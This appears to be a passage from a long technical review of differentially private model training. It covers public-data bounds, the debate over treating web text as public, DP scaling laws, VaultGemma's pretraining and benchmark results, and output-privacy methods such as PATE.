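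Bu and colleagues tracked these quantities in an image model. During pretraining, tr(H) rose within five passes over the data and stayed high until about the fortieth pass. During fine-tuning it fell quickly, so the same noise did much less harm.

The CIFAR-10 results fit both explanations, but the two have different implications for large models. If high curvature only slows training, a developer with more data and computing power can train for longer. If noise sends the run into a bad basin, further training may not correct the problem.

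### Convex problems where combining the data gains nothing

For convex problems, Ullah, Menart and colleagues (2024), in *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization*, proved a limit on what public data can add. Suppose a developer has n_pub public records and n records in total, all from the same distribution and all complete with labels (the answers the model should learn to predict). In the units used for the earlier lower bounds, no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk on new data below about

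min{ 1/√n_pub, 1/√n + √d/(nε) }.

A developer gets the first error by discarding the private data and training normally on the public records, and the second by treating every record as private. No way of combining the public and private data can beat the better of these two methods on every problem by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

With a billion parameters, 100,000 private records and ε = 1, the second error is about 0.32. On the hardest convex problems, ten public records give the same error, since 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. For a trillion-parameter model and a dataset the size of VaultGemma's (12.7 billion sequences), the public data become the better choice at about 130 million sequences, or 1% of the total.

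The proof extends the earlier fingerprinting argument. Privacy limits how much the answer can depend on each private record, and the public records are too few to give an accurate answer alone.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, proved essentially the same bound at about the same time, assuming that the algorithm treats all coordinates alike. They also showed that the constants can be improved. Their method for estimating an average gives private records less weight than public ones, so it needs less noise to protect them. This can at most halve the squared error of the better of the two separate estimates, the same gain as averaging two equally accurate estimates. Still, a similar method for training reduced test error on CIFAR-10 by up to 18.9% for one network.

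These bounds are consistent with the large gains from pretraining because they describe the hardest problem of a given size. In that problem, all directions are alike, so the public and private records provide the same kind of information. In Ganesh and colleagues' construction, the public records are used to solve the high-dimensional part of the problem and the private records to solve the rest. Non-convex losses can easily create this division. Some convex losses can too, since Ganesh and colleagues proved a version of their result for a quadratic loss with parameters in a bounded set.

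A difference between the public and private distributions does not by itself create this division. *Lower Bounds for Public-Private Learning under Distribution Shift* (Setlur, Thaker and Ullman, 2025) studies estimating averages and linear regression when the correct answers for the two datasets differ by up to a distance τ. If τ is larger than the error the developer will accept, the public data don't help. If τ is smaller, either the public data are enough alone, or the developer needs as many records in total as a fully private method would.

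Public data help when the public and private tasks share structure that is hard to learn privately. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses regression tasks whose solutions may be completely different but all lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. A learner can estimate the subspace from the public tasks, so the private data only have to determine k numbers instead of d, the full dimension. The error is close to that of private regression in k dimensions, plus a term for mistakes in estimating the subspace. No amount of public data could solve the private task on its own.

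### Public data without labels

Ullah and colleagues found that public data can remove the dependence on d even if they have no labels. Their result covers generalised linear models with parameters in a bounded set, where a private algorithm without public data can't avoid that dependence. The method has three steps:

1. Find the space that the public feature vectors span, which has at most n_pub dimensions.
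2. Project the private feature vectors onto it and train privately there.
3. Convert the result back into a full set of parameters.

Discarding the other directions does little harm, because new examples from the same distribution rarely depend on them much. With about n_priv × ε public examples, where n_priv is the number of private ones, the error is about

1/√n_priv + 1/√(n_priv × ε).

In the example with a billion parameters and ε = 1, about 100,000 unlabelled public examples reduce the error from 0.32 to roughly 0.006. The same number of labelled public examples would give an error of about 0.003 without any private data, so the main benefit is that the developer doesn't need public labels. More unlabelled examples would not improve the rate, and fewer would worsen it.

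*Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data* (2024) gives methods for using unlabelled public data from a somewhat different distribution than the private data. Accuracy depends on the two distributions being similar enough, but the privacy guarantee holds even if they are not.

Ullah and colleagues extended their approach to neural networks and derived an error bound that depends on the network's depth and the size of its weights instead of its parameter count. However, the algorithm has to build a list of representative networks and choose one at random, favouring those with low loss. This would be impractical for a large model. The distinction between labelled and unlabelled data also matters less in language model pretraining, because each next word in a text serves as the label for the words before it.

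### Whether web text is public

All these results depend on the assumption that some data need no protection. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, argue that developers often make this assumption about web text without good reason. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A man called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it with the right number. The company's guarantee still holds, because the number came from the pretraining data.

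GPT-2 memorised the phone number of a real person, Peter W., who had included it in a report to the government. Its training data also contained a transcript of a private online chat, whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had published it. A programmer reportedly uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet by accident. A coding assistant memorised the key, and another user withdrew the money.

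Tramèr and colleagues argue that training on public information can cause harm beyond that of publishing it. They compare it to doxing, where someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them in one place. Doxing causes harm even if every detail was already public, and a language model can similarly spread information far beyond its original context. They also worry that calling publicly pretrained models private could reduce trust in differential privacy where it protects all the data, as in a census.

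Ganesh and colleagues, who proved the value of public pretraining, write that they agree with all the concerns that Tramèr and colleagues raise. *VaultGemma* makes the same objection to private fine-tuning, which can't erase what a model memorised during pretraining. The paper warns that private fine-tuning may create "a false sense of security", especially when anyone can download the weights and search them for memorised text. The team therefore applied differential privacy to the whole of pretraining.

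Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully selected text or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) show how a developer might best use such text. They pretrained a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. They then fine-tuned its last layers on emails from 148 employees of the energy company Enron, with a privacy guarantee that covered each employee's emails as a whole.

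Chen and colleagues used part of the private data to decide how much text to take from each of 16 sources. They had to learn only 16 numbers, so the method required little noise. At ε = 1, the tailored mixture gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 16.8, compared with 19.9 for equal amounts from every source. The experiment did not include a model pretrained on ordinary web text, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by avoiding such text. Openly licensed text can also still contain personal information about other people, because the licence covers only copyright.

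### Whether the benchmarks resemble private data

Tramèr and colleagues' second objection is that the tests that make public pretraining look so effective use "private" data that closely resemble the "public" data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, the best private model trained from scratch had an accuracy of about 39% at ε = 8. With pretraining on 4 billion other web images, accuracy rose to 86.8% at ε = 1. ImageNet served as the private data in these tests, though any researcher can download it, while the "public" images came from JFT, a Google dataset that outsiders can't obtain.

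Another common test is to pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet already contains all ten CIFAR-10 classes. OpenAI's image model CLIP classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without using any CIFAR-10 training data, which amounts to perfect privacy for that data. Good results on this test are weak evidence that private fine-tuning would work on hospital records or other data that rarely appear on the web.

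Thaker and colleagues responded with three image datasets on which CLIP did poorly without fine-tuning. On PCam, which tests tumour detection in images of lymph nodes, its accuracy was 51.2%, close to guessing. It scored 1.6% on one set of satellite images with 62 classes and 56.3% on another with 45. They then privately trained only a final layer on top of CLIP's features, which did better than private training from scratch on all three datasets, by up to 67%.

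However, the gain on PCam, the only medical dataset of the three, was at most about 4%. Thaker and colleagues also used batches of only 32 images, which is very small for private training, so training from scratch might have done better with other settings.

Tramèr and colleagues themselves cite later work by Leonard Berrada and others, who pretrained on general images and fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays. Their results were close to the best non-private results, but without a comparison to private training from scratch, it is unclear how much pretraining contributed.

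Chen and colleagues included that comparison in their own tests on chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks an image with a disease above one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. At ε = 1, pretraining on a tailored mixture of public X-ray data gave an average AUC of 0.711 over 14 diseases. That was 0.037 higher than with an equally weighted mixture, and in most cases the tailored mixture at least doubled the improvement over training from scratch. Public data can therefore help with a sensitive medical task, but how much they help depends heavily on their relevance.

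The experiment also shows that the boundary between public and private data can be unclear. One of Chen and colleagues' public sources was CheXpert, a collection of patients' X-rays that a hospital had released for research. Berrada and others had used it as private data, and Tramèr and colleagues list it among the sensitive datasets that could make better benchmarks.

Even the choice of public data can leak private information. When Chen and colleagues removed the noise from the step that learns the mixture, an attack showed that its ε was at least 5.6 in the worst case. With the noise, the attack could show only that ε was at least 0.13.

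### Models too large for a user's device

Public pretraining works best with large models, which run on a company's servers, so users have to send their data to the company. Tramèr and colleagues describe a choice between two ways to reach the same accuracy. A large model with private fine-tuning protects the people in the training data but exposes users' inputs to the company. A small model trained without privacy protection may reveal its training data, but it can run on a user's phone, so the inputs never leave the device. When they wrote, encryption methods that let a server compute on data it can't read were still several orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

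Thaker and colleagues point out that training only a final layer takes much less memory and computation than fine-tuning a whole model. This makes training on a user's device easier, but the device still has to run the rest of the model to compute the features. Companies have also developed more capable small models since 2022, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper. Neither final-layer training nor better small models help with a frontier-sized model, which is far too large for a phone.

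### Pretraining on a small public share

A compromise is to use public data only early in pretraining, when noise does the most harm, and to train privately after that. Bu and colleagues tried this with an 86-million-parameter image model, training it first without privacy on 1.3 million ImageNet images and then privately on 11 million more. They switched when results on held-out public images stopped improving, so deciding when to switch used none of the privacy budget.

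By their analysis, the ideal update at each step would combine public and private gradients, with more weight on the public ones when the noise is stronger. They instead chose a single switch because combining the two is hard to implement across many machines.

At ε = 8, the model correctly classified 41.5% of the images in the private dataset's 11,000 categories, compared with about 47% for the best non-private models. At ε = 2, its accuracy was still 39.8%. To test how useful the model was for other tasks, Bu and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and compared it with two models of the same design.

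| Pretraining | Fine-tuning without privacy | Fine-tuning at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Public part only | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| Public part, then private part at ε = 8 | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| Both parts without privacy | 91.4% | 90.9% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the private phase gave more than half of the improvement that the same phase gave without privacy, but with private fine-tuning it gave only 0.3 points out of 6.2. The comparison isn't exact, because the model in the last row processed twice as many images.

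This approach reduces the unprotected share of the data to about 10%, but the developer still has to find data that can properly be called public. ImageNet would be a doubtful choice, since Tramèr and colleagues note that it includes photographs of children and nudity.

For text, openly licensed collections may be large enough to supply a tenth of the pretraining data, which for VaultGemma would be 1.3 trillion tokens. The Common Pile contains 8 TB of text, or roughly 2 trillion tokens at four bytes per token, before any filtering. The model would still have to learn from the other 90% with noise on every parameter, so its quality would depend on whether that data and the computing power were enough to outweigh the noise.

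## The view that data and compute can outgrow the noise

At a given noise multiplier, DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to a batch of a million records as to a batch of a thousand. After averaging, the noise in the larger batch is a thousand times smaller. On the scaling view, a developer with enough records and computing power can therefore overcome the noise at any model size. The Google researchers who built VaultGemma hold a version of this view. They acknowledge that private models still lag behind ordinary ones but expect further research to narrow the gap.

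### How batches and records lower the noise

Shanmugam and colleagues measured the effect of batch size while training an image classifier at ε = 4 on 50,000 images. The last two columns give the length of the average gradient divided by the length of the noise, for an easier task with 10 classes and a harder one with 100.

| Batch size | Noise multiplier | Noise length | Gradient ÷ noise, 10 classes | Gradient ÷ noise, 100 classes |
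|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.88 | 5.71 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 1.38 | 2.23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 1.01 | 1.75 | 0.20 |

The largest batch is 16 times the smallest, but the noise is only 5.7 times shorter, because a larger batch needs a higher noise multiplier for the same ε. The harder task gained much less from large batches, because its average gradient got shorter as the batch grew.

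The benefit of a larger batch depends on what share of the dataset the batch makes up. If the share is tiny, random sampling provides strong protection, and the noise multiplier barely has to rise as the batch grows. The noise-batch ratio (the noise per coordinate of the averaged gradient) then falls almost in inverse proportion to the batch size, while extra records make little difference. If the share is large, the multiplier has to rise almost as fast as the batch, and the ratio levels off near √(K log(1/δ)) / (nε) for K steps and n records. The batch size at which the ratio levels off grows roughly in proportion to n√(ε/K).

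Data and compute work best when increased together. In their study of scaling laws, McKenna and colleagues calculated the noise-batch ratio for runs of 16,000 steps. Repeatedly doubling only the batch size or only the number of records lowered the ratio by less each time, while doubling both kept lowering it at a steady rate.

### Why the largest batch is not the best

Large batches leave fewer steps for the same computation. Developers often pick the smallest batch beyond which the noise per step stops falling. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) explains that this rule works only when the number of steps is fixed. If the number of passes over the data is fixed instead, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, and the noise keeps falling until the batch contains the whole dataset. Following the rule would then mean making only one update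 per pass, which is too few to train the model well.

Gaponov and colleagues measured this trade-off by training their 30-million-parameter language model at ε = 8 for one pass over about 586,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A batch of 32 allowed 18,300 steps, while a batch of 16,384 allowed only 36. The best batch sizes were 32 to 64 sequences without privacy and 1,024 to 4,096 with it. Those larger batches left about 140 to 570 steps, and the noise vector was roughly as long as the clipping length.

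Even a well-chosen batch size could not make up for the small dataset. At a batch size of 1,024, training with Adam reached a loss of 6.33 with privacy and 4.82 without it.

Researchers already knew that private training benefits from very large batches. McKenna and colleagues credit this finding to two 2022 papers, one by Anil and colleagues, who trained the text model BERT, and one by De and colleagues, who trained image classifiers. Sander and colleagues later studied how private image models scale, but did not limit total computation. When computation is limited, a developer who wants larger batches has to use a smaller model or train for fewer steps.

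### Measuring a scaling law without training every private model

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Ordinary scaling laws need only the number of parameters and training tokens. A scaling law for private training must also include ε and the number of records, and training a model for every combination would take far too much compute. McKenna and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that the loss depends only on the model size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio.

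The experiments used BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences and lasted 128,000 steps. The runs for each model size covered 18 noise-batch ratios, from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) down to 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), as well as training without noise.

Many of these runs added far too little noise to provide useful privacy. With a batch of 1,024, for example, a ratio of 2⁻²⁰ corresponds to a noise multiplier of about 0.001. But a batch of about a million with a noise multiplier of 1 has the same ratio. If the assumption is right, the small-batch run predicts the loss of the large-batch private run, which takes more compute.

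The researchers turned the measurements into predictions as follows:

1. Smooth the measured losses, so that they always fall with more steps and rise with more noise.
2. Extend each training curve beyond 128,000 steps with the formula L = E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps and E, A and α are fitted to that curve.
3. Interpolate between the measured model sizes, step counts and noise levels.
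4. For a given compute budget, list the combinations of model size M, batch size B and steps T that use it up. Training takes about 6 × M × B × S × T arithmetic operations (FLOPs), where S is the number of tokens in a sequence.
5. For each combination, use a privacy accountant to find the smallest noise-batch ratio that the chosen ε and number of records allow. Then look up the predicted loss and choose the combination with the lowest.

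They also tried to fit a single formula, adding a power of the noise-batch ratio to an ordinary scaling law. It worked when the loss was low but failed when there was a lot of noise, because the loss rises along an S-shaped curve as noise increases, so they used interpolation for their main results.

### Smaller models and more tokens

For a given amount of compute, training with differential privacy works best with a much smaller model and far more text than training without it. At 10²² FLOPs, McKenna and colleagues put the best size at about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. A smaller model needs less compute per token, so the developer can use the large batches that reduce the noise.

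Without privacy, the usual recommendation is about 20 training tokens per parameter. With differential privacy at ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so using 50 to 5,000 times more tokens per parameter makes the model about 7 to 70 times smaller for the same compute budget.

Ignoring this difference worsens results and wastes compute. For 10 million records and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, ordinary scaling laws would suggest something close to BERT-Large, with 335 million parameters, trained with batches of about 1,300. This setup gave very poor results at most privacy levels. McKenna and colleagues also compared their recommended settings with BERT-Large and two smaller models that used larger batches. The recommended settings matched the best of these three models with a fifth of the compute.

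With a fixed dataset and a fixed ε, extra compute eventually brings little or no improvement in private training. Without privacy, developers can keep lowering the loss by training larger models on more text. The table shows some estimates of where the limit for private training falls.

| Records | ε | Compute limit (FLOPs) | Best model size | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 4.62 |
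| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 2.81 |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 1.36 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 1.23 |

Developers can lower a model's loss by collecting more data instead of weakening the privacy guarantee. The predicted loss with 100 million records at ε = 4 is the same as with 10 million records at ε = 64. The guarantee at ε = 64 is practically worthless because e⁶⁴ is more than 10²⁷. A developer who can collect ten times as much data is therefore much better off doing that than raising ε.

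The limits are rough. For 100 million records at ε = 1, the paper's main text gives a limit of about 10²⁰ FLOPs, some 50 times lower than the one in the table. The loss flattens gradually, so the limit probably depends on how small an improvement still counts. The repeated model size of 330 million parameters may also reflect the range of the experiments instead of a real optimum, because it is almost exactly the size of BERT-Large, one of the largest models in the study.

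### Weak points in the predictions

The main assumption, that batch size matters only through the noise-batch ratio, was only partly true. When McKenna and colleagues trained their smallest model at a fixed ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the final loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. They ruled out several explanations, including a badly chosen learning rate, but did not find the cause. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results, so the assumption may be safer for the large batches that private training needs.

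Another problem is that the predictions don't account for any loss of benefit from training on the same text again. The experiments used slightly less than one pass over the text, but many of the recommended settings require far more. For 10 million records at ε = 1, the best run has about 9,600 steps with batches of 78,000, or 75 passes over the data. McKenna and colleagues say that their results best describe a case where a fixed number of people each supply an endless stream of new text.

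For a billion-parameter model, they suggested using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ FLOPs. Google then trained a model of that size with more records, more compute and a stricter privacy guarantee.

### How Google trained VaultGemma

VaultGemma has one billion parameters and the same basic design as Google's Gemma 2 models. According to *VaultGemma*, the team trained it on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as the largest Gemma 2 model. The dataset consists mainly of English web pages, code and scientific articles. The team shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens to free up computation for large batches.

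The run had 100,000 steps, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. From these figures, the model processed

517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about four passes over the dataset. The usual estimate of training compute is then

6 × 10⁹ × 5.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

This is 53,000 tokens per parameter, within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. Without differential privacy, the same compute could have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

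The large batches made the noise small. The noise-batch ratio was 0.614 / 517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying this by the square root of a billion gives a noise vector only about 4% as long as the clipping length, compared with 32 times as long in the earlier example with batches of 1,000. But the average gradient can also be much shorter than the clipping length, because the gradients of different sequences partly cancel, so even this much noise could still have hurt training.

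Each of VaultGemma's batches still held only about one in 24,500 of the training sequences. For the same dataset, number of steps and guarantee, the formula for very large batches gives a noise-batch ratio less than a tenth of VaultGemma's. The team could therefore have lowered the ratio much further without more data, but only by using more compute for larger batches, so compute limited this run more than data did.

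The training used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip held a complete copy of the model, which avoided the problem of clipping a gradient whose parts are on different machines. Each chip processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before each update, so one update could use up to 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences.

That number is slightly larger than the average batch because random sampling makes batch sizes vary, while computers work most efficiently with batches of a fixed size. The team padded smaller batches to that size and dropped sequences from larger ones, and the privacy accounting allowed for both. Padding took up less than 2% of the batch.

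To plan the run, the team refined the earlier scaling law. For each model size and noise level, they trained with seven learning rates and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the best one. They also trained separate runs of five different lengths instead of reading intermediate losses from one long run. The planned run's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence that developers can predict the loss of private pretraining, at least up to a billion parameters, but it doesn't show that the resulting model will be competitive.

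### How VaultGemma compares with ordinary models

*VaultGemma* compares its model with two that had no privacy protection: Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the seven tests named in the paper, most of which are multiple-choice.

| Test | What it covers | Random guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
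|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | harder school science | about 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-E | easier school science | about 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | how a description continues | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA | social situations | about 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
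| TriviaQA | general knowledge | near 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The table supports this only loosely. GPT-2 scores higher on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-C. Its largest lead is 13 points, on ARC-C, where VaultGemma scores barely above chance. VaultGemma is clearly ahead only on TriviaQA, and leads by less than one point on ARC-E and BoolQ. GPT-2 also has 50% more parameters, which gives it some advantage.

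Gemma 3 beats VaultGemma on every test, by only 3 points on SIQA but by more than 20 on HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Since Gemma 3 also has a newer design, a fairer way to measure how much privacy lowers performance would be to compare VaultGemma with a version trained on the same data without clipping and noise. The published comparison does not include one.

The results are mixed for the scaling view. Data and compute made it possible, for the first time, to train a private language model with a billion parameters from scratch at ε = 2. But the same compute could have trained a far larger non-private model, and the private model still performed much worse than a non-private model of the same size.

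### Making the noise cancel itself

DP-SGD draws new noise at every step, independent of all the earlier noise. Over a run, these draws add up. Correlated noise reduces the total by making each step cancel part of the noise from earlier steps. Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *DP-λCGD*, study a simple version. If z_t is the new random draw at step t, the algorithm adds

z_t − λ z_(t−1)

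to the gradient, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, this is ordinary DP-SGD.

Cancellation requires larger draws for the same guarantee, because someone who sees all the updates can use the repeated noise to learn more about the gradients. If training uses each record once and the privacy calculation ignores random sampling, the draws must be larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − λ²).

Over 1,000 steps, independent draws with a standard deviation of 1 add up to noise of about √1,000 ≈ 32 per coordinate. With correlated noise and λ = 0.9, only a tenth of each draw remains after the next step, except for the last draw, which nothing cancels. The total is √(0.1² × 999 + 1) ≈ 3.3. However, the correlated draws have to be 2.3 times larger, which raises the total to about 7.6, less than a quarter of the total for independent draws.

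Reusing the same records reduces this benefit. If every batch contains the whole dataset, λ = 0 is the best choice for this method, so correlating the noise doesn't help. Kalinin and colleagues also found that the best λ is smaller when the privacy calculation takes random sampling into account, because sampling already reduces the noise needed.

Earlier methods had to store old noise, and each stored vector takes as much memory as a full gradient, or 4 GB for a billion parameters. One early method stored a vector for every step of training. Kalinin and colleagues store only the state of the random number generator and use it to recreate the previous noise vector. This added less than 2% to the running time for the larger models they timed, which had up to 632 million parameters.

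Their method was more accurate than DP-SGD at every privacy level they tested when they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, and at most levels when they fine-tuned BERT on film reviews. These tests were small, and none involved pretraining a language model. VaultGemma-style training might benefit from the method because it uses each sequence only about four times, but its very low sampling rate already gives DP-SGD strong protection.

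### Private versions of Muon

The Muon optimiser has done well in ordinary language model training, so several groups have tested whether it keeps its advantage when noise is added. Shanmugam and colleagues saw large gains over DP-SGD in image classification. Their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 was 50.3%, which they reached by combining Muon with a filter that smooths the noise across steps. That is low compared with the 73.9% that He and colleagues reached at ε = 8 with a small classifier, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

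Gaponov and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They tuned the learning rate and momentum separately for each optimiser and batch size. On CIFAR-10, private Muon usually had the lowest average loss, but its lead exceeded the variation between runs only at the smallest and largest batch sizes.

In language modelling, Muon lost its advantage at the batch sizes that suit private training. Without privacy, at a batch size of 1,024, Muon reached a loss of 4.10 and Adam 4.82. With privacy, Muon was the best optimiser only at batch sizes up to 256, and by at most 0.09. Adam achieved the lowest private loss, 6.33, while Muon's best was 6.51. Gaponov and colleagues ran each language experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, the results give no reason to expect that Muon alone would close VaultGemma's gap.

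### Tuning small models instead of large ones

Finding good settings for a large private model requires many expensive training runs. In ordinary training, developers can avoid much of this expense by using μP (maximal update parametrisation), a set of scaling rules that adjust the learning rate in each layer so that the best value for a narrow model is also the best for a wide one.

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) explains why these rules fail when noise dominates. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. For a layer with *a* inputs and *b* outputs, the spectral norm of the noise grows in proportion to √*a* + √*b*, while that of the clipped gradient stays about the same. If the developer reduces the learning rate to keep the whole update at the right size, the useful part shrinks as the layer gets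 wider.

Their solution is to give the small model the same ratio of noise to gradient in every layer as the large one. Noise does less harm in narrow layers, so the small model has to train with extra noise, about twice as much if its layers are a quarter as wide. The developer then searches for the best learning rate on the small model and converts it for the large one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether learning rates tuned on a GPT-2 model of 76 million parameters would work on one of 788 million at ε = 2. Each search run took 11 minutes on the smaller model instead of 30 on the larger one. The same learning rates worked well at both sizes, but the training text was a small collection of Shakespeare, read one character at a time. The method doesn't yet work between models with different numbers of layers.

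Its rules may not suit VaultGemma-sized batches either, because Wang and colleagues assume that the noise is much larger than the gradient and expect simpler rules to apply when huge batches make the noise small. Transfer could still reduce the compute needed for scaling experiments, since the VaultGemma team tried seven learning rates for every model size and noise level. That would save compute for the final run but would not reduce the noise in it.

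### Whether a larger private model has followed

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model publicly reported to have been pretrained with differential privacy. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first billion-parameter language model trained this way from scratch. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026), by Sinha, one of VaultGemma's developers, still uses it as the main example of private training at production scale. Wang and colleagues cite it as their example of large-scale private pretraining. A company could have trained a larger private model without announcing it, but the published evidence for the scaling view extends only to one billion parameters.

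## The view that outputs should be protected instead of weights

Google published VaultGemma's weights, so its guarantee has to hold against someone who can inspect every parameter. Companies run many of the largest models on their own servers, and users see only the text that comes back. On this view, DP-SGD gives such models more protection than they need, and a company can train without noise and randomise the answers instead. At each step a language model produces one score per token in its vocabulary, which doesn't have to grow with the parameter count. The models in this section have vocabularies of about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

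*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) traces this idea to Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman, who called it private prediction. Its main difficulty is that every answer uses some of the privacy budget, whereas a model trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of questions.

### Teachers that vote

The best-known method is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), from Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It answers a question in three steps:

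1. Split the private data into separate parts and train a model, called a teacher, on each part without noise.
2. Ask every teacher the question and count the votes for each answer.
3. Add random noise to each count and release only the answer with the highest total.

Each record belongs to one teacher, so it can change at most one vote, however large the teachers are.

Suppose 250 teachers classify an image of a handwritten digit, and 200 vote for "7" and 50 for "1". The system adds Laplace noise of scale 20 to each count. Changing one record moves at most one vote, say from "7" to "1", which makes the counts 199 and 51. A change of 1 in a count alters the probability of any noisy total by a factor of at most e^(1/20). Two counts change, so the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^0.1, and ε is 0.1.

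The noise rarely changes the winner. If an answer trails by g votes, its chance of overtaking the leader is

(2 + g/20) / (4e^(g/20)).

The chance of overtaking the leading digit is 0.13% for "1", which trails by 150 votes, and 0.014% for each of the eight digits with no votes. The total chance of a wrong winner is therefore at most about 0.24%. If the teachers had split 126 to 124, the result would be close to a coin toss.

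For 100 such answers, adding up the budgets gives ε = 10, and a standard composition theorem gives 5.8. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues reduced this to 2.04 by taking the actual votes into account. This lowers ε because an answer that nearly all teachers agree on reveals very little about any record. However, an ε computed from the votes depends on the private data, so publishing it can leak information. The 2016 results don't account for this, but *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed how to add noise to the reported ε.

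Each answer from the teachers adds to the privacy loss, so they label only a fixed number of public inputs, and the developer trains a new model, the student, on those labels. Training the student is post-processing, which adds no privacy loss, so the student can answer unlimited questions and the developer can publish its weights. With 100 labels, a student classified 98.0% of handwritten digits correctly at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.2% without privacy. On photographs of house numbers, a student trained with 1,000 labels was 90.7% accurate at ε = 8.19, compared with 92.8% without privacy.

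Papernot, Song and colleagues applied PATE to a harder task, classifying 150 types of printed character, using 65 million images and 5,000 teachers. Their version first makes a noisy check of whether the leading answer has enough votes, and declines to answer if it does not. This saves privacy budget on disputed questions, which use the most of it and are the most likely to be mislabelled. The teachers supplied 10,762 labels at ε = 2.03, and the student reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 82.2% without privacy. The original voting method supplied 4,000 labels at ε = 4.3, and its student reached 72.4%. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) analyses another variant, which uses privacy budget essentially only on questions where the vote is nearly tied.

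### Generating private text one token at a time

Written text is much harder to protect than a label, because a 500-token answer requires 500 private choices. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes the usual procedure, which requires no training. Suppose a hospital wants artificial discharge notes that resemble its real ones. It puts a different real note into each of many prompts and asks a pretrained model for something similar. A private algorithm combines the predictions from all the prompts into one token, adds that token to every prompt and repeats.

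Language models already choose tokens at random, and this randomness can provide the privacy. Suppose one record can change any token's score by at most Δ. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) shows that sampling a token then has an ε of at most 2Δ/τ, where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. The hospital can reduce Δ by averaging the scores over B prompts and clipping each prompt's contribution to a limit C, which makes Δ equal to C/B.

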